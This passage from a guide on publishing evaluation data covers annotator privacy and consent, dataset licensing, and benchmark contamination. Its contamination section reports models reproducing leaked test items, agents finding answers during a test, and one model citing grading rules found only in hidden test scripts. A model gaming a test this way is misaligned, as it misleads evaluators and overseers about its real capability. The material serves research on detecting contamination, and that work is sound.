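| Release that people agreed to | Public release of pseudonymous data for future research | Sharing of de-identified data for any purpose, including publicly |
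| Withdrawal | Within 14 days of submitting | At any time during the study, without penalty |
| Later deletion | The authors remove a person's entries from their copy on request | Google deletes personal data on request but may keep data that do not identify the person |
| Pay for people who stop early | Only for the stages they completed | An incentive set out in a separate form |
| Review | University of Oxford ethics committee | Internal review at Google |

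In both studies, people could decline any background question. Aroyo and colleagues also published less than they collected. They list gender, ethnicity and age group among the released fields, plus country for the larger part, but not disability or sexual orientation. Even so, the 123 annotators of the smaller part fall into 30 combinations of two genders, five ethnic categories and three age groups, an average of about four people per combination. The 16 multiracial annotators are spread over six of those combinations.

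The DICES consent form gave Google very wide rights, and a careful reader would have known that the ratings could be made public. The background survey form was less clear. It said that Google would receive people's answers only "in the aggregate", and that an outside publication or data release might include those answers. Some annotators may have taken this to mean that only group totals would appear, but the dataset lists each annotator's traits individually.

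PRISM publishes far more detail about each person, so Kirk and colleagues took more precautions. They asked people not to include names or addresses, and ran a program that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. They found no personal details in the 167 participant-written texts that the program flagged, but did not check the unflagged texts for details it had missed. The dataset's terms forbid users to try to identify anyone. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk remains, because the conversations cover subjects such as abortion, religion and disputes at work.

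Some PRISM participants are easy to single out. The sample includes five Hindus, four Sikhs and one person from Oceania outside Australia and New Zealand. Combining any of these facts with age, gender and country would probably leave only one matching row in the data. Kirk and colleagues also released participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion, including 264 different answers for ethnicity.

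The PRISM consent form also covered less than the terms of release allowed. Participants learned that the data would be public and serve future research. The form did not mention companies or model training, but the terms let users develop AI systems with the data. Kirk and colleagues explained more clearly than Google in what form the data would appear, but less clearly what others might do with it.

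### People who vote on public comparison sites

People who vote on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, are annotators too, and they write the questions that the models answer. Nobody recruits them for a study, and they accept the site's terms by using it.

Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to use votes and prompts for research and share them with the models' developers, who may use them to improve their products. The company may also publish data from the site, including personal information. It takes no responsibility for copies that others make, and tells users not to submit anything personal that they wouldn't want the public to see. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users own their prompts but give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use and earn money from them, subject to any account settings it offers.

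Arena gives a more reassuring account in its FAQ, where it says that it publishes some conversations so that researchers can check its rankings, and that it first removes identifying details so that nobody can link the conversations to a user. An older version, from when the site was called LMArena, promised that it never shared any personal information. The two accounts are compatible only if "identifying details" means account data. A prompt that includes the user's own CV still identifies them after Arena has removed their account name. Arena's terms forbid users to enter personal information, which puts the responsibility on people who may never have read the terms.

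Votes are less risky to release than prompts, because a vote for one model over another reveals almost nothing about the voter. Under its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena has committed since July 2025 to sharing all the votes behind its public leaderboard, with the names of the models, so that others can recompute the ranking. It may also publish some of the prompts and answers if the users have agreed. This division is sensible, because others can check the ranking without the prompts. Researchers do need the prompts to study why people preferred an answer, and asking users separately for permission to release them at the moment of voting would be better evidence of consent than a general policy.

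### Conflicts between protection and other aims

Protecting annotators' identities can deprive them of credit, and some may want their names on the dataset. A publisher can offer a voluntary list of contributors and keep it separate from the codes. But anyone who reads the list learns who took part, which is what the colleague in the example needed to know. Readers could often infer gender, and sometimes region, from the forty names. A publisher who names contributors should therefore publish fewer background details, or none. Arena's terms allow it to credit users by an anonymous identifier, which protects them but gives them nothing they could show an employer.

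Removing background details also prevents anyone from checking whether a dataset underrepresents a group. The people at greatest risk are often those whose views these details were meant to reveal. Merging PRISM's four Sikhs into "other" would make them harder to find, but researchers could no longer analyze their responses separately. Kirk and colleagues complain that their own "other" category mixes people who identify as Indigenous with people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab. A publisher can partly avoid the problem by releasing codes and ratings to everyone, and backgrounds only to researchers who sign an agreement. This slows reuse, but most of the uses described in earlier sections need only the codes.

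Consent is also less voluntary when people need the money. Shmueli and colleagues point out that many Mechanical Turk workers live in poorer countries such as India and Bangladesh, and that US rules require extra safeguards for economically disadvantaged people. Paying participants is normal in research, but the payment should not be so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Lowering the pay would be a poor remedy, because the same people would face the same risk for less money. Participants who left PRISM halfway through a stage earned nothing for that stage, which gave them a reason to continue even if they had become uneasy. It is better to remove this pressure by paying for the time worked and paying the same to those who refuse publication. The publisher then has to replace some ratings, but this is a small burden if it leaves people free to refuse.

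All these choices matter more when annotators rate harmful or political content, and the work itself can hurt them. Shmueli and colleagues cite annotators of broadcast news at the Linguistic Data Consortium who reported nightmares, after which the consortium arranged activities to relieve stress. Aroyo and colleagues warned their annotators that they might see offensive conversations and let them leave at any time. Such a warning is useful only if annotators can leave without penalty.

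Publication is also dangerous because a person's ratings of hateful posts show what they tolerate. Kaushik and colleagues describe a project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. From data like these, others could infer which workers were inclined to use offensive language or good at it, although the workers had only done as the researchers asked. Safety researchers need such material, so Kirk and colleagues left PRISM unfiltered. The publisher can still protect annotators by giving each person a new code for every batch of sensitive items, so that identifying someone in one batch doesn't reveal their ratings in the others. Users can still correct for strictness within a batch, but they can't follow one person across the whole dataset. That loss is worth accepting for ratings that could get someone fired or put them in danger at home.

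## Choosing a licence for items, outputs and ratings

Annotators' agreement to publication determines what a publisher may do with their ratings, but an evaluation also contains other people's work. A licence gives others permission to copy and reuse a work, and only the rights holder can grant one. A publisher therefore has to find out who holds the rights to the items, outputs and ratings before choosing a licence for each.

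SummEval, the collection of 1,600 rated news summaries, has at least six layers.

| Layer | Who may hold rights in it | What the original release does |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | CNN and the Daily Mail | Leaves them out |
| System summaries | The systems' developers | Includes them with the developers' consent |
| Reference summaries | The news publishers for one per article, the researchers or crowdworkers for ten | Includes them |
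| Ratings | The researchers, if anyone | Includes them |
| Definitions of the four qualities | The researchers | Prints them in the paper |
| Scoring code | The researchers and the developers of the metrics in it | Includes it |

Users download the articles from another website, and a script in *SummEval*'s repository joins them to the summaries and ratings. The release still contains some news text because it includes outputs from eight extractive systems, which build summaries from the article's own sentences.

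The repository's instructions name no licence for the ratings. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on automatic judges unrelated to the PRISM conversation dataset, lists the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, for a copy of SummEval on Hugging Face. That copy holds only average scores, and Narayanan needed the individual ratings. He was denied access to the original download in August 2026, so he used another copy, also under the MIT licence, whose maker had added the full article to every row. Narayanan points out that the licence covers the copier's own material and "cannot convey rights in the underlying journalism". He used the articles to prompt his LLM judge but did not redistribute them.

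Relying on a label like this can be expensive. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a collection of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, and connects it with Bartz v. Anthropic. In that case, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

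Ratings can also have different terms from the texts they describe. The licence for Topical-Chat, a set of conversations, lets people share the data on the same terms. The researchers behind USR, an automatic metric, published ratings of responses to those conversations without stating a licence, but released their code under the Apache 2.0 software licence. *PRISM* does not treat the code licence as covering the ratings.

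Licence terms can even change between years of the same contest. According to Popov and colleagues, WMT's professional ratings from 2023 are under Apache 2.0, while the organisers released the 2024 and 2025 data for research. A company building a commercial metric can use the 2023 ratings under that licence but should ask about the later data.

### Whether anyone can own a rating

In the United States, copyright protects original expression but not facts. In the leading case, Feist Publications copied telephone listings from Rural Telephone Service, which had refused to license them, for a directory covering 11 service areas. Two lower courts ruled for Rural before the Supreme Court reversed them, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co* (1991). The Supreme Court held that nobody can copyright names, towns and telephone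 numbers, however much work went into collecting them. A compilation can earn protection for an original selection or arrangement of facts, but Rural's listings had neither.

A row recording that annotator 3 gave summary 5 a score of 2 resembles a telephone listing. The score expresses an opinion, but it is a fact that the annotator gave it, and a scale from 1 to 5 leaves little room for originality. Ratings do require judgement, and in CDN v. Kapes (1999) a federal appeals court protected a newsletter's estimates of wholesale coin prices for that reason. But combining information from many sources into a price estimate involves more choices than choosing a score from 1 to 5, so ordinary ratings have a weaker claim to copyright.

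Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, assume that dataset creators usually hold some copyright in what they add. Their main example is SQuAD, for which crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. The assumption is reasonable for questions, annotators' comments and guidelines, but much less so for a column of scores.

European Union law adds a right that does not depend on originality. Article 7 of *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) protects database makers who have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. They can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of the database. Only makers with ties to the EU have this right, so an American university normally cannot claim it.

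Whether a file of ratings qualifies depends partly on how one describes the annotators' work. The directive protects investment in obtaining data, not in creating it, and *Database Directive* (2019), a study of how the law works, lists this distinction among the law's unclear points. If annotators create the ratings, their pay may not count as a relevant investment, although the cost of checking the ratings might. If the publisher is collecting opinions that the annotators already hold, their pay may count too.

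The same file of ratings may be free to use in one country and protected in another. A publisher who wants people to reuse the ratings should license them anyway, because a licence removes the doubt even where they turn out not to be protected.

### What the usual licences permit

Most open datasets use a licence from Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licence terms. The Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement (CDLA) is less common but was written specifically for data.

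| Terms | What others may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Anything, including selling the data | None, and credit is voluntary |
| CC BY 4.0 | Anything, including selling the data | Give credit and indicate changes |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 (share-alike) | Anything, including selling the data | Give credit, and publish adapted versions under the same licence |
| CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) | Copy and adapt for non-commercial purposes | Give credit and indicate changes |
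| CDLA-Permissive 2.0 | Anything, including selling the data | Include the agreement when sharing the data |
| Research-only agreement | Usually research within a named institution | Often an application, a signature and a ban on passing on the files |

Research-only terms vary and can cover more than the released files. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026), which presents a dataset of business conversations, limits both the data and anything derived from it to research use.

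Longpre and colleagues say it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. A developer who trains an automatic metric on share-alike ratings therefore cannot be sure whether the metric must carry the same licence. CDLA-Permissive avoids this question by putting no conditions on the results of analysing the data, including trained models.

Developers who ignore a dataset's terms may hope to rely on fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed copying. Longpre and colleagues expected this defence to be weaker for datasets made specifically to train models. A later case gives developers some reason for caution. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence (2025), a US federal court rejected the defence for ROSS, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' rival service. The ruling may not extend to chatbots,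 because the tool was not generative AI, but a metric trained on another company's annotations looks more like ROSS's tool than a chatbot does.

A simple choice for the group with the two summarisers would be CC BY for its guidelines and its own systems' summaries, CC0 for the ratings, and MIT for the analysis script. It could link to the news articles instead of copying them. CC0 suits the ratings because people often combine many sets, and crediting hundreds of sources is a burden. Since CC0 does not require credit, the group would depend on academic custom for citations of the ratings.

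### Merging three datasets

Suppose a researcher wants to publish one training table made from three sets of rated summaries. Set A is under CC BY, set B under CC BY-NC and set C under CC BY-SA. The researcher converts all the scores to one scale and mixes the rows, which makes the table an adaptation of any set that the law protects.

| Sets in the table | Possible licence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
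| A and B | CC BY-NC | A allows the extra restriction, and B requires it |
| A and C | CC BY-SA | A allows any terms that keep the credit, and C requires its own licence |
| B and C | None | B forbids commercial use, and C requires a licence that allows it |
| A, B and C | None | B and C still conflict |

CC BY-NC-SA combines the non-commercial and share-alike conditions, but it cannot be used to release an adaptation of CC BY-SA material. CC BY-SA requires adaptations to carry the same licence or one that Creative Commons has approved as compatible, and CC BY-NC-SA has not been approved.

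The researcher can instead publish a collection, in which each set stays unchanged in its own file under its own licence. A and C remain available for commercial use, while anyone who wants to sell the collection has to remove B. Keeping the files separate matters particularly in Europe, because under the Creative Commons 4.0 licences a new database can count as an adaptation if its maker holds the European database right in it and has copied a substantial part of a licensed database into it.

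Another solution is to publish a script that downloads the three sets and merges them on the user's computer, as SummEval's script does with the news articles. The share-alike condition applies only when someone shares an adaptation, so a researcher can merge the sets privately for non-commercial work. The researcher could also ask B's publisher for separate permission, which is often quickest when one person holds all the rights.

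*HearSay Benchmark* (2026), a test of what audio models reveal about speakers, shows how awkward it is to combine data under different licences. It uses speech under CC BY, vocal sounds under CC BY-SA and age labels under a research-only agreement. The team offers the benchmark only to researchers who apply for non-commercial academic use, but also promises terms compatible with CC BY-SA for the vocal sounds. It can do both only if people can also get the vocal sounds without the non-commercial condition.

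*Messier* (2026), a collection for comparing agents across benchmarks, leaves each component under its original terms and applies the MIT licence only to the team's own code and results tables. Where a benchmark's terms are unclear or access is restricted, the team publishes at most item identifiers and whether each agent passed. Other researchers can still run paired comparisons on those results, but they need the questions from the original source to find out why an agent failed.

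### Missing and wrong labels

These rules are useful only if people can find the right licence. Longpre's team of lawyers and machine learning researchers examined 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models, looking for terms that the creators had given to the data rather than the code. They found none for 570 datasets (31%). They then compared their findings with the labels on three websites.

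| Website | Datasets with no licence shown | Labelled for commercial use | Auditors agreed | Auditors found a restriction | Auditors found no licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 349 | 58 | 112 |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 462 | 176 | 122 | 164 |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 351 | 313 | 7 | 31 |

The auditors estimated that Hugging Face labels allowing commercial use were correct only 38% of the time. They attributed the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

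Longpre and colleagues also report that the websites' licence labels were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. Those figures include restricted datasets for which the website showed no licence. The shares wrongly labelled as open to commercial use were about 9%, 15% and 2%. The audit counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which is disputed, so some of the restrictions may not bind everyone.

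The audit left out common benchmarks such as MMLU, so its percentages do not describe test sets directly. It did include several collections of human preferences between model answers, which raise the same licensing questions as ratings. A later audit, *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025), suggests that test data has similar problems. It examined 398 contest tasks with interpretable licences and found inconsistencies in the licence or access conditions of 80%, including software licences on data. For 38% of tasks, the problems suggested a breach of the law.

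Longpre's group extended its work to speech and video in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024). Researchers at Queen's University in Canada began following licences from datasets into models and applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of steps from a model to an application. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets with a permissive label and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text. Permissive licences such as MIT require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice, which is hard to do if the publisher never included them.

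The newest of these audits, *Don't Trust the Label*, traces 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of chains, at least one link had no declared licence. Where the dataset, model and application all had one, permissive terms reached the application 95.1% of the time and share-alike terms 4.7%. Dropping a dataset's terms is not necessarily a breach, because the law has not settled whether a model trained on the data inherits them. The chains also overlap heavily, since a few popular datasets feed many applications, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data. The audit is good evidence that downstream users rarely see a dataset's conditions, but weaker evidence that they are breaking the law.

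Researchers disagree about what a missing licence means. Jewitt and colleagues say that the creator keeps all rights by default, and *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) warns in its list of benchmark licences that "not stated" does not mean unrestricted. Longpre and colleagues argue that creators who stated no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on the country and the risk they accept. The stricter reading is safer for articles, questions and other original text. In the United States, bare scores may carry no rights to reserve. A publisher can spare users this uncertainty by putting a file with the full licence text in each layer's folder.

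### Limits in model providers' terms

Many evaluations now include text from commercial language models, either as outputs for people to rate or as ratings by an LLM judge. In 2023, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Other providers have set similar limits. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's terms accounted for 12.3% of the licences in their audit, second only to CC BY-SA.

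A model provider's terms of use are a contract with its customer, whereas a copyright licence concerns rights in the text itself. A research group that calls the model has accepted the contract, but someone who later downloads the group's files may not have. That person might still face other legal claims, and Longpre and colleagues consider the position unsettled.

It is also unclear whether the group breaks the contract by publishing. Releasing a file of rated answers does not compete with OpenAI, but others could use the file to train a competing model. Testing a chatbot against the released answers seems less likely to be prohibited than training one to imitate them. Using the ratings to train a scorer that steers a chatbot's training falls somewhere in between.

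Researchers usually deal with a model provider's terms in a sentence. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*, used GPT-4o to merge neighbouring sentences in WMT test data. They state that OpenAI's terms allow research use, and plan to release everything they created under a permissive licence. They would still be bound by their contract with OpenAI, because the licence can cover only their own rights. Anyone publishing model outputs should label each machine-written text and judgement with the model's name and the date, and keep a copy of the terms that applied. Users who want to avoid any risk from those terms can then remove the labelled rows.

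### For and against restrictive terms

Restrictive licences appeal to people who give their work for the public good and don't want a company to sell it without paying them. They also let a publisher earn money from commercial users. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, puts non-commercial terms on both its code and data and offers companies a separate licence. Longpre and colleagues add that creators know best what their data is suitable for, and that a licence is one way to tell others.

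Non-commercial terms can prevent evaluators from using test data even when they could produce useful results, as with a start-up that wants to test its translator or a consultant whom a hospital pays to compare two systems. It is also sometimes unclear what counts as non-commercial, for example when a university runs a test for a company. The terms burden careful users more, because people who never read them use the data anyway. In the 2026 audit, none of the 89 models trained on Wukong, a dataset that forbids commercial use, kept the restriction in its own licence.

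Restrictive licences also limit which tests a commercial evaluator can run. In Longpre's audit, datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms covered 3.4 kinds of task on average, compared with 1.7 for commercially usable ones. This difference comes partly from text that researchers generated with OpenAI's models, so it does not show that restrictive licences encourage richer data. More than 35% of the datasets in the Turkic, Japonic and Sino-Tibetan language families had restrictive terms.

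The case for open terms is stronger for ratings by paid annotators than for volunteers' stories, recordings or conversations. A non-commercial licence gives paid annotators no share of later income unless the publisher has promised one, and it stops companies from checking results that affect them. Volunteers received nothing for their contributions, and a company could profit from the material itself.

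### Licences for language communities

Some communities have written their own terms because neither open nor non-commercial licences gave them enough control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga Licence for language data. The name refers to guardianship, and under the licence the organisation is a guardian of the data on behalf of Māori rather than its owner. People who want to use the data have to ask permission, and the benefits are supposed to return to the community.

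Two African licences are designed to combine sharing with payment. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from researchers at the University of Pretoria, gives easier terms to users in Africa and other developing countries than to users in wealthy countries, who are expected to give something back to the community. The Esethu licence accompanied an isiXhosa speech dataset in 2025 and is meant to direct income from commercial use into further work on the language. These licences can favour a local start-up over a foreign company, whereas a standard non-commercial licence would restrict both.

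These terms make reuse slower. In a shared task covering thirty languages, the organisers would need to check separate conditions for each community's data, and an evaluator abroad may have to negotiate before running any tests. Special terms also conflict with share-alike data, as set B does in the merger example, so the organisers would have to keep the files apart.

In 2026 the tools that track licences still had no category for community licences. *Don't Trust the Label* sorted licences into seven categories, none of them for terms that share benefits with a community. The researchers excluded chains with custom licence names that they could not classify, and counted the label "other" as no declared licence. A community licence under either label would not appear in the audit's figures on obligations, and a company relying on similar software might never learn that it had to ask for permission.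 Communities that want to enforce such terms therefore also need to control access to the files, as Te Hiku Media does by requiring permission. They can still publish scores on those files openly if the scores do not reveal the texts or recordings.

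## Publishing test data without letting it into training data

Controlling access to files also addresses the strongest technical argument against releasing them. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so test items and answers that anyone can download may end up in the training data. A model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model can solve 60% of such questions. If 300 of them were in its training data and it has memorized every answer, it will get those 300 right and about 420 of the other 700, for a score of 72%. Another model that can solve 65% and had none of the test in its training data will rank below it. The inflation is the leaked share times the share of questions the model would otherwise get wrong, here 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points.

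### Five routes into a model

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the kind of information that reaches the model.

| What reaches the model | Example | Does a private test set prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test item, exact or paraphrased | A crawler copies a benchmark from a code repository | Yes |
| The material behind the item | A private medical test draws on published case reports | No |
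| The outcome that the item asks about | The training data includes the event that the model has to predict | No |
| The pattern of the items | New word problems follow a familiar template | No |
| The answer, during the test | An agent finds it on the web or in a project's version history | No, if the agent can reach it |

Test items spread beyond the official download. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, point out that researchers print example questions in papers and copy them from one project to the next, and that dataset websites show test items in their previews. Researchers also send items to commercial models whose owners may keep them for training. In March 2023, OpenAI began excluding some of this data from training, but not what people typed into ChatGPT. Human evaluation data can leak in the same way, because anyone who asks a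 commercial LLM to rate outputs sends it the source texts and often the references.

Hiding a test doesn't help if its answers are already public. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a test that asks whether a product review is positive, when the review's web page also shows the customer's star rating.

A model can find answers during a test if the evaluator's setup allows it, so a benchmark's publisher cannot rule this out in advance. Angulo and colleagues recommend that evaluators cut off network access, remove leftover solutions and read the transcripts. Few evaluators report such precautions. Of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations that Angulo and colleagues reviewed, two fully described controls against leaked items and none covered all five routes.

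### Detecting contamination

If the training data is open, researchers can search it for the test items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an item as suspicious if eight-word sequences from the training data cover more than 80% of it. Such searches miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a fairly small model on rephrased test items raised its scores to GPT-4's level. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes similar results, in which training on test items with words masked or altered helped models almost as much as training on the unaltered items.

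Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to look in the model's behaviour for signs that it was trained on the test data. One sign is that the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the words of the test items, although it may do the same for any predictable text. Another is that it can complete a question from its first half, but the first half may make the rest easy to guess. Later training on human feedback can also erase the unusually high probabilities.

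*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) used a stricter method. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) test questions from 20 benchmarks, one at a time after a few solved examples, and let the models keep writing after each answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out another complete test question with its options or context and its reference answer, none of which had been in the input. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, continued a programming test in its original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

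| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
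| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

Marking the leaked items wrong moved ERNIE from first place to last. The adjusted score shows how much of the original score came from leaked items, but it is a poor estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. With 80.1% of the items marked wrong, the highest possible score was 19.9, so the model had solved about 86% of the items with no detected leak. On HumanEval, it solved all six such items. Either ERNIE is good at these tasks or it had memorised more items than it wrote out.

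The method also undercounts some leaks and overcounts others. A model may have trained on a test without reciting any of it. HumanEval+ poses much the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference programs, and only 6.1% of its items counted as leaked for ERNIE. On WinoGrande, where items come in nearly identical pairs, 13% to 14% of items appeared leaked for all four models, probably because a model can produce one sentence of a pair by slightly changing the other.

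### Old questions and new ones

Comparing a model's scores on public test items and on new ones of the same kind can test how much memorization contributes. In a well-known case from 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but the newer problems may have been harder. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

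More recent tests change existing tasks. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so the drops suggest that the models were familiar with the originals but don't prove contamination.

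The same team found more specific evidence in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work on the command line. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned grading rules that appeared only in the hidden test scripts, while its predecessor did so on one. For example, when asked to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although its instructions included no ranges. Music textbooks give conventional ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence, but the difference between the two versions is harder to explain as guesswork.

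### Markers, encryption and licences

The simplest safeguard is a canary string, a long random code that the publisher puts in every test file. Developers can delete any crawled document that contains the code, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. Filtering works only if developers do it and if people who copy the test items also copy the code. A model that reproduces the code may have learned it from a web page about the benchmark rather than from the test files. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, carried a canary string, yet OpenAI found in 2023 that the benchmark was too compromised to use.

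Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting test files and publishing the key next to them. A password-protected zip file is enough, because the aim is to stop automatic crawlers, not determined cheats. The password is needed because some crawlers unpack compressed files. The method takes almost no effort and leaves the data open to every reader, but it fails as soon as someone posts the decrypted text. GPQA comes in a password-protected archive, yet ERNIE wrote out more than a third of its items. Nobody has shown how those items got into ERNIE's training data.

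In the comments on Turner's *we built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers*, a reader objected that a program that cleans up disguised text for evaluators can also clean it up for scrapers.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest the CC BY-ND 4.0 licence, which forbids sharing adapted versions, to stop people from reposting the decrypted items. The licence probably protects less than they expect, because it lets users copy a work into other formats and doesn't count the necessary technical changes as adaptations. Someone who unzips a file and reposts the same words may therefore be complying with it. The licence also stops other researchers from publishing translated or corrected versions.

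A licence that expressly forbids training would state the publisher's wishes more clearly. But it would bind only people who need the publisher's permission, and a developer may claim not to need it because training is fair use. Crawlers also don't check licences. Such terms are most useful with companies that want to comply, or as grounds for a complaint after someone finds a leak.

### Gates, servers and delayed release

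A publisher can also put the files behind a form, as Hugging Face allows with its gated repositories. Crawlers can't fill in the form, and the publisher has a record of who received the data. But the form doesn't restrict access to copies hosted elsewhere. Narayanan, for example, couldn't get into the original SummEval download but found an open copy on another site.

The publisher of a held-out test set can release the questions and keep the answers on a server that scores the predictions teams upload. Jacovi and colleagues list several weaknesses of this arrangement. A developer who doesn't know that the questions belong to a test may collect them and pay people to answer them. The server also needs maintenance, and the host usually has to pay for any human judgements the scoring requires. Researchers often avoid the server. For five datasets with such leaderboards, Jacovi and colleagues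 found that an average of 4.2 models per dataset had never been submitted, because their developers reported scores on the public development questions instead.

Repeated submissions also leak information about the test data, because teams can keep whichever changes raise the score. The contest site Kaggle limits this by giving feedback on one part of the test data and ranking teams on another.

A stricter arrangement is to run competitors' code on private data. SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in which teams try to predict how people answered three unpublished surveys from the UN refugee agency, UNICEF and the World Bank. Teams submit code, which the organisers run on the survey answers with the network disconnected, and get back only one score and the running time. The organisers publish the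 survey questions, the grading program and a generator of practice data with invented answers. This design protects both the respondents and the test. But without results for individual items, nobody can make a paired comparison, and models that run only on their owners' servers can't take part.

Testing a proprietary model usually means sending the test questions to its developer, as OpenMined points out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, and the Microsoft project *TRUCE* both propose ways to run a test without revealing it to the developer.

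Publishers who want everything to be open eventually can delay the release until they have scored the systems, as WMT does with its human ratings. The scores are then uncontaminated for every system whose training ended before the release, unless someone sent the items to a company that trains on them. Systems trained later may have trained on the items. Publishers should therefore record when the items first went to an outside service and when they became public, so that readers can compare both dates with each model's training cutoff.

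Regularly replacing the items extends this protection. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions so that each model is tested on some it could not have trained on. Someone has to keep writing or collecting these questions, and scores from different months are not directly comparable, for the same reasons that ratings from different campaigns are hard to compare. New questions may also follow familiar patterns. Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure that generates the items so that others can produce new ones, but developers can also learn from it what to expect.

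### Do private tests stay useful longer?

A leaked test eventually stops distinguishing between models, but so does a test that all the leading models have mastered. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone has reached. They measured this with an index for 60 text benchmarks:

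S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. An index near 1 means that the top five are practically tied. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top scores ranged from 99.2% to 98.2%. The researchers estimated the standard error at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92.

They counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. They found no meaningful difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones, and concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated, and age and size predicted saturation more consistently than whether a benchmark was public or private.

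The study included only four private benchmarks, which is far too few to show whether private tests last longer. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 highly saturated benchmarks, chance alone would produce such a split about 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. And if privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, at least two of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time.

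The count of 29 also depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items, so that very large tests would not dominate. This treats MATH-500 as having about 22 items. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, which they class as low. When they used the actual item counts for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same saturation level.

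Saturation doesn't measure contamination either, since models may tie on a clean test because they have all learned the skill or because the test is too small. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, but its top models still tied in this study, with an index of 0.99 and scores of only around 79%. The test may still protect against memorisation even though it can't separate the leaders.

### What secrecy costs

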